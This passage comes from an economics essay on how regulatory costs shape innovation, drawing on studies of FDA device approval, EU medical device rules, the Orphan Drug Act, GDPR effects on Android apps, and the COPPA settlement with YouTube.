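For each reclassified type, he estimated how the share of serious events among all reported problems had changed, then compared this change with the type's age. The change was more favorable for older types. On the fitted line, the change in risk reaches zero at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. More than 80% of Class III types and a quarter of Class II types are already past these ages.

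The exact ages deserve little weight. They come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and when Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age was weaker for Class III devices and statistically indistinguishable from zero for Class II. The general idea that age matters is more convincing than the specific thresholds, but it also limits how far the results extend to new products, including AI diagnostic software, which are all much less than 63 years old.

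### The cost of going first

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied three decades of FDA approvals and found that the first companies to bring a new kind of device to the agency spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the process than the companies that followed them. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants.

Stern estimated that the delay adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs* puts this at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million. The delay also uses up time in which the pioneer could have sold without competition. In an earlier version of the study, Stern estimated that it took 16–21% of that period, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical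 Tech Regulation*.

Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how technologically novel a device was. Uncertainty about the requirements seems to have mattered more than regulators' unfamiliarity with the technology. The FDA did not yet know how to judge the results for a new category, and the company did not know which data to collect. In the earlier version of the paper, Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA later published guidance. Approval times for subsequent entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Much of the pioneer's extra cost was therefore avoidable without lowering the standard of safety.

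Small companies were less likely to go first. In the version of the study that the Smith School described, financially constrained companies were 25–52% less common among pioneers than among followers. A small company with one product and limited cash can't easily pay its staff through seven more months without sales. It may also lack the money for pioneering research under any rules, so the FDA may not account for the whole gap.

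In a discussion of the project at IGERT (2013), an American graduate research programme, Stern stressed that the pattern holds only for devices that were eventually approved and not later withdrawn for safety reasons. Her data leave out pioneers that ran out of money during the approval process and inventors who never applied, so the measured delay could understate how much the process discourages new kinds of device.

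### When more testing is worth its cost

Rogers and Stern measured what approval costs developers. Grennan and Town, whose study of coronary stents showed how American trials raised European demand, also estimated the value of what doctors learned from the trials. The median stent approved in the United States had been through trials with a total of 1,313 patients before it went on sale. In Europe the median was 280, counting only the fifth of stents with any published trial. In return, American patients waited an average of ten months longer for stents that reached both markets, and 17 months longer for the more advanced kind that releases a drug.

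Grennan and Town estimated the value of this information with a model in which doctors dislike uncertainty and learn from trials. In the model, about 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would receive a stent if there were no testing, 24% after the tests Europe required, and 29% after 18 more months of American-style trials. With less testing, doctors would avoid many stents that would have helped.

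More testing also keeps some stents off the market. With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents would enter over ten years if the expense deterred none of them, but only 32 if companies abandoned those that could not recoup it. Patients would lose less than this suggests, because the worse stents would tend to disappear first. The best policy for Europe would be to make trials 16–17 months longer than Europe required, which would raise the total gain to patients and manufacturers by about 4–6%.

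These figures assume that Europe learns nothing from American trials, but European doctors do read the American results. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would lose 6.4% of its gains from stents if the United States stopped its additional testing. When they account for this information, the best extra trial length for Europe falls to between six and 13 months, and the benefit falls to 1–3%. At the lower end, the benefit is too small to distinguish from zero.

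The case for testing also weakens when trials are expensive relative to sales. If trials cost five times as much and companies dropped unprofitable stents, extra testing would not raise the total gain. A market a fifth the size should have much the same effect, because a fifth of the sales would have to cover the same trial. Many devices for children have far smaller markets than that. Grennan and Town also found that European patients' gains from stents grew by about 10% between 2004 and 2013 because doctors had more kinds to choose from, not because the average new stent was better. Niche products add to that variety, and their makers find it hardest to pay for longer trials.

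Uncertainty about quality matters just as much. When Grennan and Town halved this uncertainty in their model, the benefit of extra testing almost disappeared. This helps reconcile their results with Rogers's. Stents were new, high-risk implants that differed in ways doctors could not judge without a trial, whereas most of the devices Rogers studied had long records. Lighter approval can therefore suit a 40-year-old type of device and still be wrong for a new one. Neither study weighs all the costs and benefits. Grennan and Town did not model how testing rules affect earlier stages of research, where Rogers found the slower, longer-lasting response.

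They also considered lighter approval with closer monitoring after sale. If doctors learned as much from everyday use as from trials, at no extra cost, the gains from stents would be 15–18% higher and no additional trials would be needed before sale. But they estimate that doctors were learning practically nothing from everyday use, because no one systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

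### Europe's move in the opposite direction

The European Union made approval harder with its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 after several scandals, including one over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. The regulation has applied to new devices since May 2021. Manufacturers must provide stronger clinical evidence, and they need new certificates even for devices they have sold for decades. A company with an old device and few customers must therefore pay a new fixed cost to keep selling it. The Union has extended the deadlines several times because so many certificates were still outstanding.

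No one knows how many devices have disappeared as a result. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) concludes that the effect on availability can't yet be credibly estimated. Europe had no complete register of devices before the change and still has none. Supply chains were also under strain for other reasons, including the pandemic.

The few official counts are mixed. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if the interruption could seriously harm patients. The Commission had received only 40 such notices by the time of its evaluation, though about a third concerned devices with no alternative. The count excludes devices that disappeared from the market before January 2025. By October 2024, manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications under the new regulation and received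 10,554 certificates, compared with 25,034 certificates under the old rules. National authorities have also granted 750 exemptions from the usual assessment, but these cover fewer than 750 devices because several countries often exempted the same one.

Industry surveys suggest a much larger effect. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, 52% of companies intended to move their orphan devices (those for small groups of patients) to the new regulation, while 29% planned to move none. Companies stated these intentions while the industry was campaigning for changes to the law. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* reports that a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of companies had reduced their product ranges and 17% had stopped producing devices entirely. A company could reduce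 its range by dropping ten outdated models or by dropping the only stent for infants. Manufacturers told the Commission that they had discontinued devices because of low sales and revenue that did not justify approval, but also because some products were at the end of their life.

There is even less evidence on new development. Medical-device patents granted in Europe rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, which doesn't suggest a collapse in research, but the total can't show whether companies moved away from small groups of patients. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the field, notes that until 2026 the evidence that delays under the regulation reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports. It describes a newer economic model based on how patents work: their terms run from filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a device under protection. In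 that model, three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. An increase is plausible, but its size depends on the model's assumptions.

Hospitals that make their own diagnostic tests, often because no company sells what they need, face a similar problem under a companion regulation. At one large Belgian university hospital, about half of the tests were made in-house, and 70% of those had no commercial alternative. Participants in a Commission workshop estimated that the regulatory burden would cause hospitals to discontinue 75% of in-house tests. This is a forecast by people who have to meet the rules, but the tests earn almost no private return, and some patients have no substitute for them.

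The best-documented losses are in children's heart surgery. Marc Gewillig, a paediatric cardiologist in Leuven, names ten products withdrawn by October 2022, including small stents for infants, coils for closing a blood vessel near the heart, and a heating cushion for babies (Gewillig, 2024). Manufacturing Dive reports that he told Reuters he had already been forced to improvise on three babies. His list is stronger evidence than a survey of intentions because anyone can check whether each product is still on sale, but it doesn't establish why each one was withdrawn.

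Gewillig also gives the cost of taking one device, a heart patch made from horse tissue, through the new process. The patch had needed no safety recalls or corrections. The manufacturer uploaded 230 documents with 2,634 pages, and the assessment took nine months and cost more than €811,000. At a 20% margin, the company would need over €4 million in sales to recover that sum. In CORE-MD's *Open letter to Commissioner Stella Kyriakides*, clinicians who support the aims of the regulation also call the cost of certification a critical financial barrier when a device serves a small group of patients.

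The most widely cited example is the Rashkind balloon catheter, which doctors have used since 1966 to open a passage between the upper chambers of a newborn's heart. Europe once had several versions on sale, but by 2022 only one remained, and it was also at risk, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Gewillig's list includes the Edwards and Medtronic balloons, which both had safety problems before the new regulation applied. FDA records show that Edwards recalled its balloon because it was hard to deflate and had sometimes broken apart. Medtronic began its recall in August 2020, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Rashkind Balloon Septostomy Catheter* (2020). Hayes, a company that evaluates health technology, reports two injuries and a death linked to the Medtronic balloon, and says Medtronic stopped making it for reasons unrelated to the recall.

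These two withdrawals therefore can't simply be counted as harms of the European regulation. Newborns lost access to a valuable device, but they also stopped being exposed to versions that could break inside the heart. The regulation may still have made a replacement less likely, because a company would have to pay for certification as well as the redesign of a balloon that few newborns need.

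## Orphan drugs: what happened when small markets were subsidised

When the FDA moved a device to a lighter class, it removed part of the fixed cost of approval. Under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, companies developing drugs for rare diseases still have to run trials, but taxpayers cover part of their cost and the companies get extra protection from competitors.

### Why a small market still needs an expensive trial

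A clinical trial needs enough patients to tell a real benefit from chance. That number depends on how well the drug works and how much patients differ, not on how many people have the disease. A trial that needs 300 patients needs them whether the disease affects 3,000 people or three million, but they are much harder to find among 3,000. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the fixed cost of developing a drug hardly varies with the size of its market and may even be higher for the smallest markets. Trials of orphan drugs have about a third as many patients as other trials on average, but markets differ in size by far more than that. A disease with 10,000 patients has one-hundredth as many as a disease with a million.

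Regulation creates part of this cost. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) treats the FDA's approval requirements, which Congress tightened in 1962, as a minimum quality standard. In the model, some diseases have enough patients to support a less thoroughly tested drug but too few to support one that meets the standard. In the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, companies marketed only ten drugs for rare diseases. Some left promising compounds undeveloped because they couldn't patent them or because trials would have cost too much relative to sales.

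### What the Act offers

*Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009* (Kesselheim, 2010) describes the benefits a company can receive. The table also includes the cut Congress made to the tax credit in its 2017 tax reform.

| Benefit | What the company gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 50% of the cost of clinical testing, now 25% | Lowers the fixed cost |
| Grants | Federal money for clinical trials | Lowers the fixed cost |
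| Fee waiver | No application fee to the FDA | Lowers the fixed cost |
| Market exclusivity | Seven years in which no competitor may sell the same drug for the same disease | Raises the return |

Orphan exclusivity often adds much less than seven years of protection. It runs at the same time as any patents, and a drug with a new active ingredient gets five years of exclusivity even if it treats a common disease.

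At first, a drug qualified only if its developer had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering the cost from American sales. This tested private return directly, but officials found it hard to apply and companies didn't want to show the government their financial projections. In 1984 Congress replaced it with the limit of 200,000 patients. Government inspectors later called that number an arbitrary ceiling, based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. A patient count is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to a drug's return unless one also knows the price.

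### Which diseases gained new trials

To measure the Act's effect, Yin started from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that the National Organization for Rare Disorders published soon after the Act passed. Using an old list excluded diseases that companies defined later to qualify. Of these diseases, 1,023 had fewer than 200,000 American patients throughout the study and 148 always had more. Yin counted the new clinical trials for each disease in each year from 1981 to 1994, mainly from a trade journal that tracked drugs in development. New trials are a better measure than approvals because approvals reflect decisions companies made years earlier.

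Companies began 16 new trials for the rare diseases in 1983 and 38 in 1984, when the patient limit took effect. New trials for the more common diseases fell from 24 to 22. Yin estimates that, over the whole period, the Act raised the rate of new trials for rare diseases by 68% relative to the more common ones. The table breaks down that effect by period and number of patients.

| Rare diseases | 1984–1986 | 1987–1989 | 1990–1994 |
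|---|---|---|---|
| All | +182% | +56% | +55% |
| Under 100,000 patients | +167% | +41% | +40% |
| 100,000–200,000 patients | +350% | +211% | +221% |

Trials for the larger group stayed well above their expected level throughout the period. For the rarest diseases, the increase was large at first but then shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yin attributes this to companies finishing tests on drugs they already had but not going on to find many new ones. The published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), reports the same contrast.

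The contrast is less certain than it looks, because the larger group contains only nine diseases and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The 68% may also be too high. Trials for rare diseases had already grown from 7 to 16 a year between 1981 and 1983, faster than the rise from 15 to 24 for the more common ones, so some of the later growth might have happened without the Act.

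In a second test, Yin looked at six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, that lost their eligibility when they passed 200,000 patients. New trials for them then fell by about 30% compared with the larger rare diseases. This supports the main result because the six lost the subsidy in different years. But the fall almost disappears when the six are compared with all rare diseases.

The Act did little for most rare diseases. By Yin's estimates, the nine larger ones gained about 36 trials, or four each, while the other 1,014 gained about 117, or one for every nine diseases. Roughly four in five rare diseases had no new trial at all. (The paper gives two inconsistent counts of the diseases that did, 168 and 226.)

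### Why a tax credit misses the smallest markets

In Yin's model, the number of patients needed to support a drug is proportional to the drug's fixed cost. A subsidy that halves this cost therefore halves the number of patients needed, but it doesn't make a drug viable for a disease that still has too few patients.

Suppose a drug costs $90 million to develop, including $60 million for trials, and each patient brings the company $3,000 after running costs. The table shows how many patients the company needs to break even. The last column is for a shelved drug, whose developer has already spent the other $30 million.

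| Tax credit on trials | New drug | Shelved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

For a disease with 15,000 patients, a company with a 50% credit would finish a shelved drug but not start a new one. Once it had used up its shelved drugs, the extra trials would stop, as Yin found for the rarest diseases. For a disease with 2,000 patients, the company would earn only $6 million, so it wouldn't develop a new drug even if the government paid for the entire trial.

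Yin says the effect was limited in small markets because a tax credit adds no revenue. That is true, but extra revenue tied to sales would not help much either. If exclusivity let the company earn 50% more from each patient, 2,000 patients would still bring in only $9 million. The company needs either a payment that doesn't depend on the number of patients or a far higher price. At $45,000 per patient, revenue from the same 2,000 people would cover the full cost without any credit.

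Grants can reach smaller markets than the tax credit. Infant botulism, a form of paralysis, affects about 100 American children a year. California's health department used grants under the Act and worked closely with the FDA to develop an effective treatment, according to Kesselheim. A tax credit would have been useless to a state agency, which has no tax bill to reduce. It is also less useful to a start-up than to a large company, because a start-up without profits has to save the credit for later years.

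### Splitting common diseases into rare ones

The 200,000-patient limit gave companies a reason to define diseases narrowly. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but the FDA granted orphan status to a drug from Titan Pharmaceuticals for its late stages, which affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Yin uses this case to show how a company could profit from splitting a disease by testing a drug on the late stages, collecting the tax credit and then selling the drug to other patients too. Doctors may legally prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved, although companies face limits on advertising those uses.

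Dividing a disease can also make medical sense, since a drug may work only for one genetic type or one stage. By June 2003, about 40% of orphan designations (the FDA's decision that a drug qualifies for the benefits) were for subdivisions of diseases on the original list. To find out how many of these subdivisions companies had defined to get the subsidy, Yin looked at which diseases had been split. Companies don't need to split a disease that is already rare, because the whole disease qualifies. Splitting a very common disease isn't worth it, because the company would lose more from the advertising limits than it would gain from the credit. If companies were pursuing the subsidy, they should mostly split diseases with just over 200,000 patients.

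The share of trials aimed at qualifying subdivisions of diseases rose steeply around the patient limit for orphan status and fell for diseases with more than about 500,000 patients. When multiple sclerosis and other diseases grew too common to be eligible, trials for their qualifying subdivisions almost quadrupled, although that estimate rests on only three diseases. Doctors also prescribed drugs for subdivisions of common diseases 3.2 times as often as other orphan drugs with the same number of officially eligible patients, which suggests large off-label sales. The drugs for subdivisions were less likely to contain a new active ingredient or to receive the FDA's faster review for important advances.

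Yin estimated that a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificial subdivisions of diseases. About two-fifths of those, or 10% of the total, would have taken place anyway under the name of the whole disease. In *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009), Yin attributed half of the Act's effect to subdivisions of common diseases, but concluded that only 10% of that half would have happened without the subsidy. On the 2009 figures, about 5% of the extra research was relabelled. The rest was new work, but some of it was on drugs whose full market was large enough that they shouldn't have needed public money.

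### Approvals and prices

Supporters of the Act point to the increase in orphan drugs. Bagley and colleagues count 274 orphan approvals in 2006–2015, compared with ten in the decade before the Act. By early 2026 about 800 treatments for rare diseases were on the market, up from 34, according to AJMC's *Is Rare Disease Policy a Stress Test of US Health Care?* (2026). The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 23 of the 46 novel drugs its main drug centre approved in 2025 had orphan designation.

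The FDA's lists show that 11 of the 23 orphan drugs worked differently from any existing therapy, compared with nine of the other 23 drugs. One of the orphan drugs, Forzinity, is the first treatment for Barth syndrome, which damages the heart and muscles. But companies also compete to treat the same rare diseases. Two other orphan drugs, Dawnzera and Ekterly, both treat hereditary angioedema, a disorder that causes attacks of swelling.

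The timing makes it hard to credit the Act with most of this growth. Orphan drugs rose from 17% of approvals in 1984–1988 to 31% in 2004–2008, but Kesselheim cites a study that found their number stayed fairly constant over that period. Their share rose because companies brought out fewer other drugs. *Market Exclusivity is not What Attracts Orphan Drug Investment, Research Finds* (Brennan, 2018) reports that the number rose later, from little more than ten approvals a year in the 1990s to almost 50 in each of the four years before 2018. By then the Act was about 30 years old. Bagley and colleagues point to higher prices and to advances in genetics, which help companies identify the patients who will benefit.

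Congress halved the tax credit in 2017, and orphan drugs still made up half of the FDA's novel approvals in 2025. This suggests that the credit is no longer essential for many of them, but it doesn't prove it, because companies had probably begun developing many of the 2025 drugs before the cut.

Prices have changed the most. In the 1980s, 25 of 40 orphan drugs in one study had annual sales of less than $1 million. By 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 per patient per year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs, according to Bagley and colleagues. One of their examples is Kalydeco, which treats cystic fibrosis in the 4–5% of patients who have a particular mutation. Its maker, Vertex, reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016.

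Insurers pay these prices partly because there is often no other treatment, and refusing to cover the only drug for a sick child is politically difficult. With so few patients, even a very expensive drug adds little to an insurer's total spending. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also prohibits American insurers from capping the total they pay for a patient over a year or a lifetime.

Fixed costs also protect the original developer from the competitors that high prices would normally attract. A company that wants to sell a generic copy must pay to develop it and win approval, then share the same small market that once discouraged anyone from developing the drug. Only 27% of orphan drugs face generic competition, compared with 50% of other drugs.

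Exclusivity seems to have added little to patent protection. For drugs approved from 1985 to 2014, it outlasted the patents in only about a third of cases and accounted for 17% of the total time without competition, according to research that Brennan reports. The share of drugs whose exclusivity outlasted all their patents fell from 50% for those approved in 1985–1994 to 18% for those approved in 2005–2014. These figures may understate the value of exclusivity, because a competitor can challenge a weak patent in court but has to wait for exclusivity to expire.

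### Paying for drugs that would have come anyway

The Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion in orphan drug credits in 2017. If a drug would have been profitable without the credit, that money adds to the company's profit but brings patients nothing new. Bagley and colleagues argue that this has become more common as prices have risen, because the limit of 200,000 patients has stayed the same.

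The main case is Humira, an AbbVie arthritis drug that was the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017. Four of its ten approved uses had orphan status, but common diseases accounted for more than 90% of spending on it. If doctors learned something from a trial for a new use, prescriptions for that disease should rise after approval. In a large insurer's records, spending hardly changed after Humira was approved for children with arthritis or Crohn's disease, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it to them. After it was approved for a painful skin disease in 2015, spending for that use rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million in a year. The subsidy therefore probably bought useful evidence about the skin disease and very little about the other two uses.

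A subsidised approval can make an existing treatment harder to afford. Doctors had used amifampridine to treat two rare muscle disorders for about 30 years before companies put it through formal trials. After the drug received orphan approval in Europe, its annual price rose from $1,600 to $60,000.

Bagley and colleagues would return to the Act's original idea and subsidise drugs that could not otherwise cover their costs. They acknowledge that officials would struggle to predict which drugs these are, and that companies would have a reason to exaggerate costs and understate sales. Alternatively, they suggest, the government could take back the tax credit if revenue turns out much higher than the company forecast. Japan already requires companies to repay research subsidies when a drug's annual sales exceed 100 million yen. Money recovered from profitable drugs could help fund treatments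 for the rarest diseases, though it would not be enough on its own to get them developed.

Some critics also say the Act diverts investment in the opposite direction. *FDA's "Orphan Drug" Designation Warps Medical Research*, an opinion article in US News & World Report, argues that easier approval for rare-disease drugs draws investors away from common diseases. Yin acknowledges that such a shift would make the Act look more effective than it was, because his comparison group would have lost trials to the rare diseases. Trials for that group still rose from 24 in 1983 to 91 in 1994, despite any such shift. But all 148 diseases in the group were fairly uncommon, so these figures don't show whether the Act reduced investment in heart disease or diabetes.

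### Patients who still have no treatment

More than 7,000 rare diseases affect over 30 million Americans. After four decades of subsidies, most of these patients still have no approved treatment. Acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas put the share at nearly 95% in the agency's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026). Low returns can't be the only reason, because scientists don't yet understand many of these diseases well enough to treat them.

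The FDA now plans to make its testing requirements more flexible. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, reports that on 14 October 2026 the agency announced that it intends to fit its requirements to the disease, the type of product and the available evidence. If this makes trials smaller or shorter, it will reduce the whole cost of testing instead of a quarter of it. But doctors may then know less about the drugs they prescribe. Bagley and colleagues already cite studies of cancer and neurology drugs in which orphan drugs often won approval on weaker trials than other drugs.

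The European Union gives orphan drugs ten years of exclusivity, three more than the United States, but its prices are somewhat lower. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* examined 814 American orphan approvals from 2011 to 2023 and found that 33% had no European authorisation. Small and medium-sized companies were less likely than large ones to have obtained one. The study suggests that companies often stayed out of the European market because they expected too little revenue, though it could not establish the cause. If that is right, longer exclusivity didn't make up for lower prices, even for drugs that companies had already developed.

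American policy still relies on high prices. A 2025 law exempts drugs for two or more rare diseases from price negotiation with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients For Affordable Drugs Now (2025), which campaigns for lower prices, puts the cost to taxpayers at nearly $9 billion, based on an estimate by Congress's budget office. The exemption raises returns most for drugs that already sell well.

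The Act is therefore a poor guide to what a tax credit could do for a product whose users have little money. The X-ray tool for rural clinics has no insurer ready to pay $100,000 per patient. A credit on the clinical study could get the tool built if its return were just below its cost, but not if the clinics could pay only a tenth of that cost. Drug companies face this problem with the neglected diseases of poor countries. The economist Henry Grabowski notes that a drug for such a disease may have millions of potential patients and still earn too little to cover its development. Priority review vouchers and advance purchase commitments are meant to supply the missing revenue.

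## Privacy rules: effects on apps and children's videos

Drugs for very small groups of patients are scarce because each one costs so much to develop, but phone apps and online videos are cheap to make, so millions exist even though many earn almost nothing. A rule that modestly raises each product's cost or lowers its revenue could therefore remove a huge number of them at once. Economists have looked for this effect after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and after a 2019 settlement that stopped YouTube from collecting data on people who watch children's videos.

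The GDPR became law in April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. An app developer must have a legal basis for using data, such as the user's consent, keep the data secure, report breaches and let users see and delete what it holds. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. These duties raise the fixed compliance cost, C. The consent rules can also lower the private return, R, because advertisers pay more for ads chosen with personal data, and ads brought in just over two-thirds of app revenue between 2016 and 2019.

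### What happened on Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Android app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps left each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the year around that quarter, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual.

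Fewer new apps also launched after the GDPR. The researchers found new apps through Google's "similar apps" suggestions, so they missed more than half of them in the quarter of launch. To avoid mistaking late discovery for a decline, they compared each quarter's new apps with earlier ones at the same age. By this measure, the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number reaching 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%.

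Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens were a challenge for 85%, and 38% of those who relied on ads reported lower revenue. The survey could not reach developers who had already left the business, so it may understate the effect.

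### Why lost entry mattered more than exit

The apps that left around the time of the GDPR accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Their developers knew how little the apps earned and could see that compliance wasn't worth the cost, but the developer of a new app has to guess how much it will earn.

Suppose an app costs $10,000 to build, and one app in 100 earns $1.2 million while the rest earn nothing. If nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed, each has an expected return of $12,000 and is worth building. Now a rule adds a compliance cost of $3,000. Among 100 existing apps, the successful one pays and stays, the other 99 leave, and users hardly notice. Among 100 planned apps, every developer faces a cost of $13,000 for an expected return of $12,000, so none goes ahead, and users lose the one they would have liked. (In practice only some developers would give up, because the remaining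 apps would then attract more users.)

When developers struggle to predict which products will succeed, many of the products that a fixed cost prevents would have turned out well. Janßen and colleagues tested how well app developers could predict success. If developers could spot failures in advance, they would drop those first, and usage of new apps would fall much less than the number of new apps. Instead, the share of Android users' activity that went to new apps fell by 45%, almost as much as the number of new apps did. This suggests that developers could predict almost nothing. But the result depends partly on adjusting for growth in the number of Android users. Without that adjustment, usage fell by 32%, which would be consistent with developers predicting somewhat better.

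The researchers estimated the loss to consumers with a demand model in which people can switch to another app when one is missing. In the model, removing 47% of apps at random reduces consumer surplus by 32%. The smaller falls in successful apps, of 44% and 40%, imply that developers can predict an app's quality only slightly, with a correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual quality. Assuming that level of foresight, the loss is 17.5%. If apps were much closer substitutes than the model estimates, even random removal would reduce the surplus by only about 13%.

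All these losses are long-run projections. They would occur in full only after every app launched before the GDPR had disappeared, which could take years, since a tenth of the apps in the data were more than about four years old.

### How much of the drop the GDPR caused

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a reply to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, argues that the earlier study probably overestimates exits because it has no control condition and leaves out a key variable, the apps that Google itself removed. Google was clearing outdated apps, clones and other low-quality products from its store on a larger scale than ever before. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have quit independently on the same day, so Google probably removed many of those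 apps. The number of apps on Apple's store barely changed that spring.

Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies, but the changes they discuss came more than a year before the GDPR or more than a year after. They also report that 30% of apps requesting privacy-sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. The GDPR could explain this difference, but Google had also been acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The apps that left had received few updates, which would be true both of apps whose developers wouldn't pay for compliance and of apps that Google considered abandoned.

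The fall in entry is harder to attribute to Google because it also happened on Apple's store. Each store gained roughly 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017, but only about half as many by late 2018. Entry began to fall before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been anticipating it, but a maturing app market would produce the same pattern. Entry on Google Play then fell further, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, which suggests that something besides the GDPR was reducing entry.

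A good comparison group could separate these explanations, but Janßen and colleagues couldn't find one. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six distant markets, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else drove the exits. This problem affects much of the research on the GDPR because the law covers foreign firms that serve Europeans, and some companies changed their practices worldwide (Johnson, 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*).

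Johnson also describes a British study that compared industries the data protection regulator watched more and less closely. In the more closely watched industries, entry fell by 12% and exit rose by 13% relative to the others. The study covers businesses rather than apps, but it has a comparison group, and its effects are far smaller than the estimated 47% fall in new apps. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but by less than that.

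The main results count all apps together, so they can't show whether the GDPR diverted development from, say, health apps to games. They do show a shift in how apps make money and use data. Apps that sold extras to their users were less likely to leave. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, partly because it was already declining. Steering developers away from personal data was one of the law's aims.

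### Lost apps and better privacy

The 32% loss excludes any privacy gain that users didn't consider when choosing apps, which Janßen and colleagues estimated separately. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. People reportedly use about 45 apps, and earlier studies estimated that each permission costs a user $0.25 to $2.50 a year. The drop in permissions would then be worth $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year, well below the estimated loss of $28.74.

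The gap is less decisive than it looks. If developers have the slight foresight described above, the loss falls to about $16. Counting permissions also misses some of what the law provides, such as the right to have data deleted and better protection against breaches. In a survey of Polish students that Johnson describes, respondents valued four of the GDPR's data rights at a total of €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. That figure covers every organisation that holds their data, not only app developers, and respondents may have overstated what they would pay. Still, the law's benefits could turn out to be larger or smaller than the loss.

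The dollar value of the lost apps is uncertain too, because the researchers had no reliable way to measure how users respond to price. This also weakens their check on whether the store had too many apps before the GDPR. They calculate that there were too many only if consumers' gains were less than 28% of what the researchers estimated.

### YouTube's settlement over children's data

The clearest evidence of diversion in this field comes from YouTube. The American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In September 2019, YouTube's parent company agreed to pay $170 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that YouTube had broken this law. From January 2020, creators had to label videos made for children, and YouTube stopped showing personalised ads with them. For these videos, it also switched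 off playlists, notifications of new releases and personalised recommendations.

In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed 5,066 popular American channels, which released 1.8 million videos between July 2018 and December 2020. They compared channels that had made children's videos before the settlement with those that had made none. The version later published in *Management Science* reports that makers of children's videos released 18% less content than they otherwise would have. Views of their channels fell by 20%, and both production and viewing became more concentrated among the top channels.

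Quality also seems to have declined. The share of videos with original content fell by 9%, and the share with human-written captions fell by 28%. The researchers measured originality by comparing each video's transcript with those of the channel's earlier videos. With 18% fewer videos overall, a 9% lower share of original ones implies about 25% fewer original videos. Some of the repetition may have been useful, because creators could replace the lost playlists with compilations.

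The table uses figures from the 2024 working paper and separates channels that had made only children's videos from those that had also made videos for other audiences.

| Response to the settlement | Children's channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 697 | 597 |
| Change in videos released | −18% | −16% |
| Change among the smallest quarter | −24% | −22% |
| Change among the largest quarter | −11% | −10% |
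| Change in children's share of videos | −2.7 percentage points | −9.5 percentage points |
| Moved entirely to other audiences | 2.3% | 36% |
| Released nothing in 2020 | 17.5% | 4.9% |

Creators' responses to the rule depended on what else they could make. Mixed channels already had viewers outside the rule's scope, so they could switch to other videos. Children's videos made up about 32% of their output before the settlement was announced, and more than a third of these channels then stopped making them. Specialists in children's videos rarely switched, but they were over three times as likely as other channels to stop making videos altogether.

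Some of the apparent switching may be relabelling. A creator whose videos suit 12-year-olds can aim them at 13-year-olds with little extra work, although YouTube also used software to detect children's videos that creators had not labelled. The drop in mixed channels' total output is less certain than their change of audience, because their output was already declining. When Johnson and colleagues used the previous year as the comparison instead, the estimated drop was less than half as large, while the estimate for children's channels hardly changed. They also cite a study of 1,676 educational channels, in which uploads fell by 9.6% and the share made for children fell by 12.8 percentage points.

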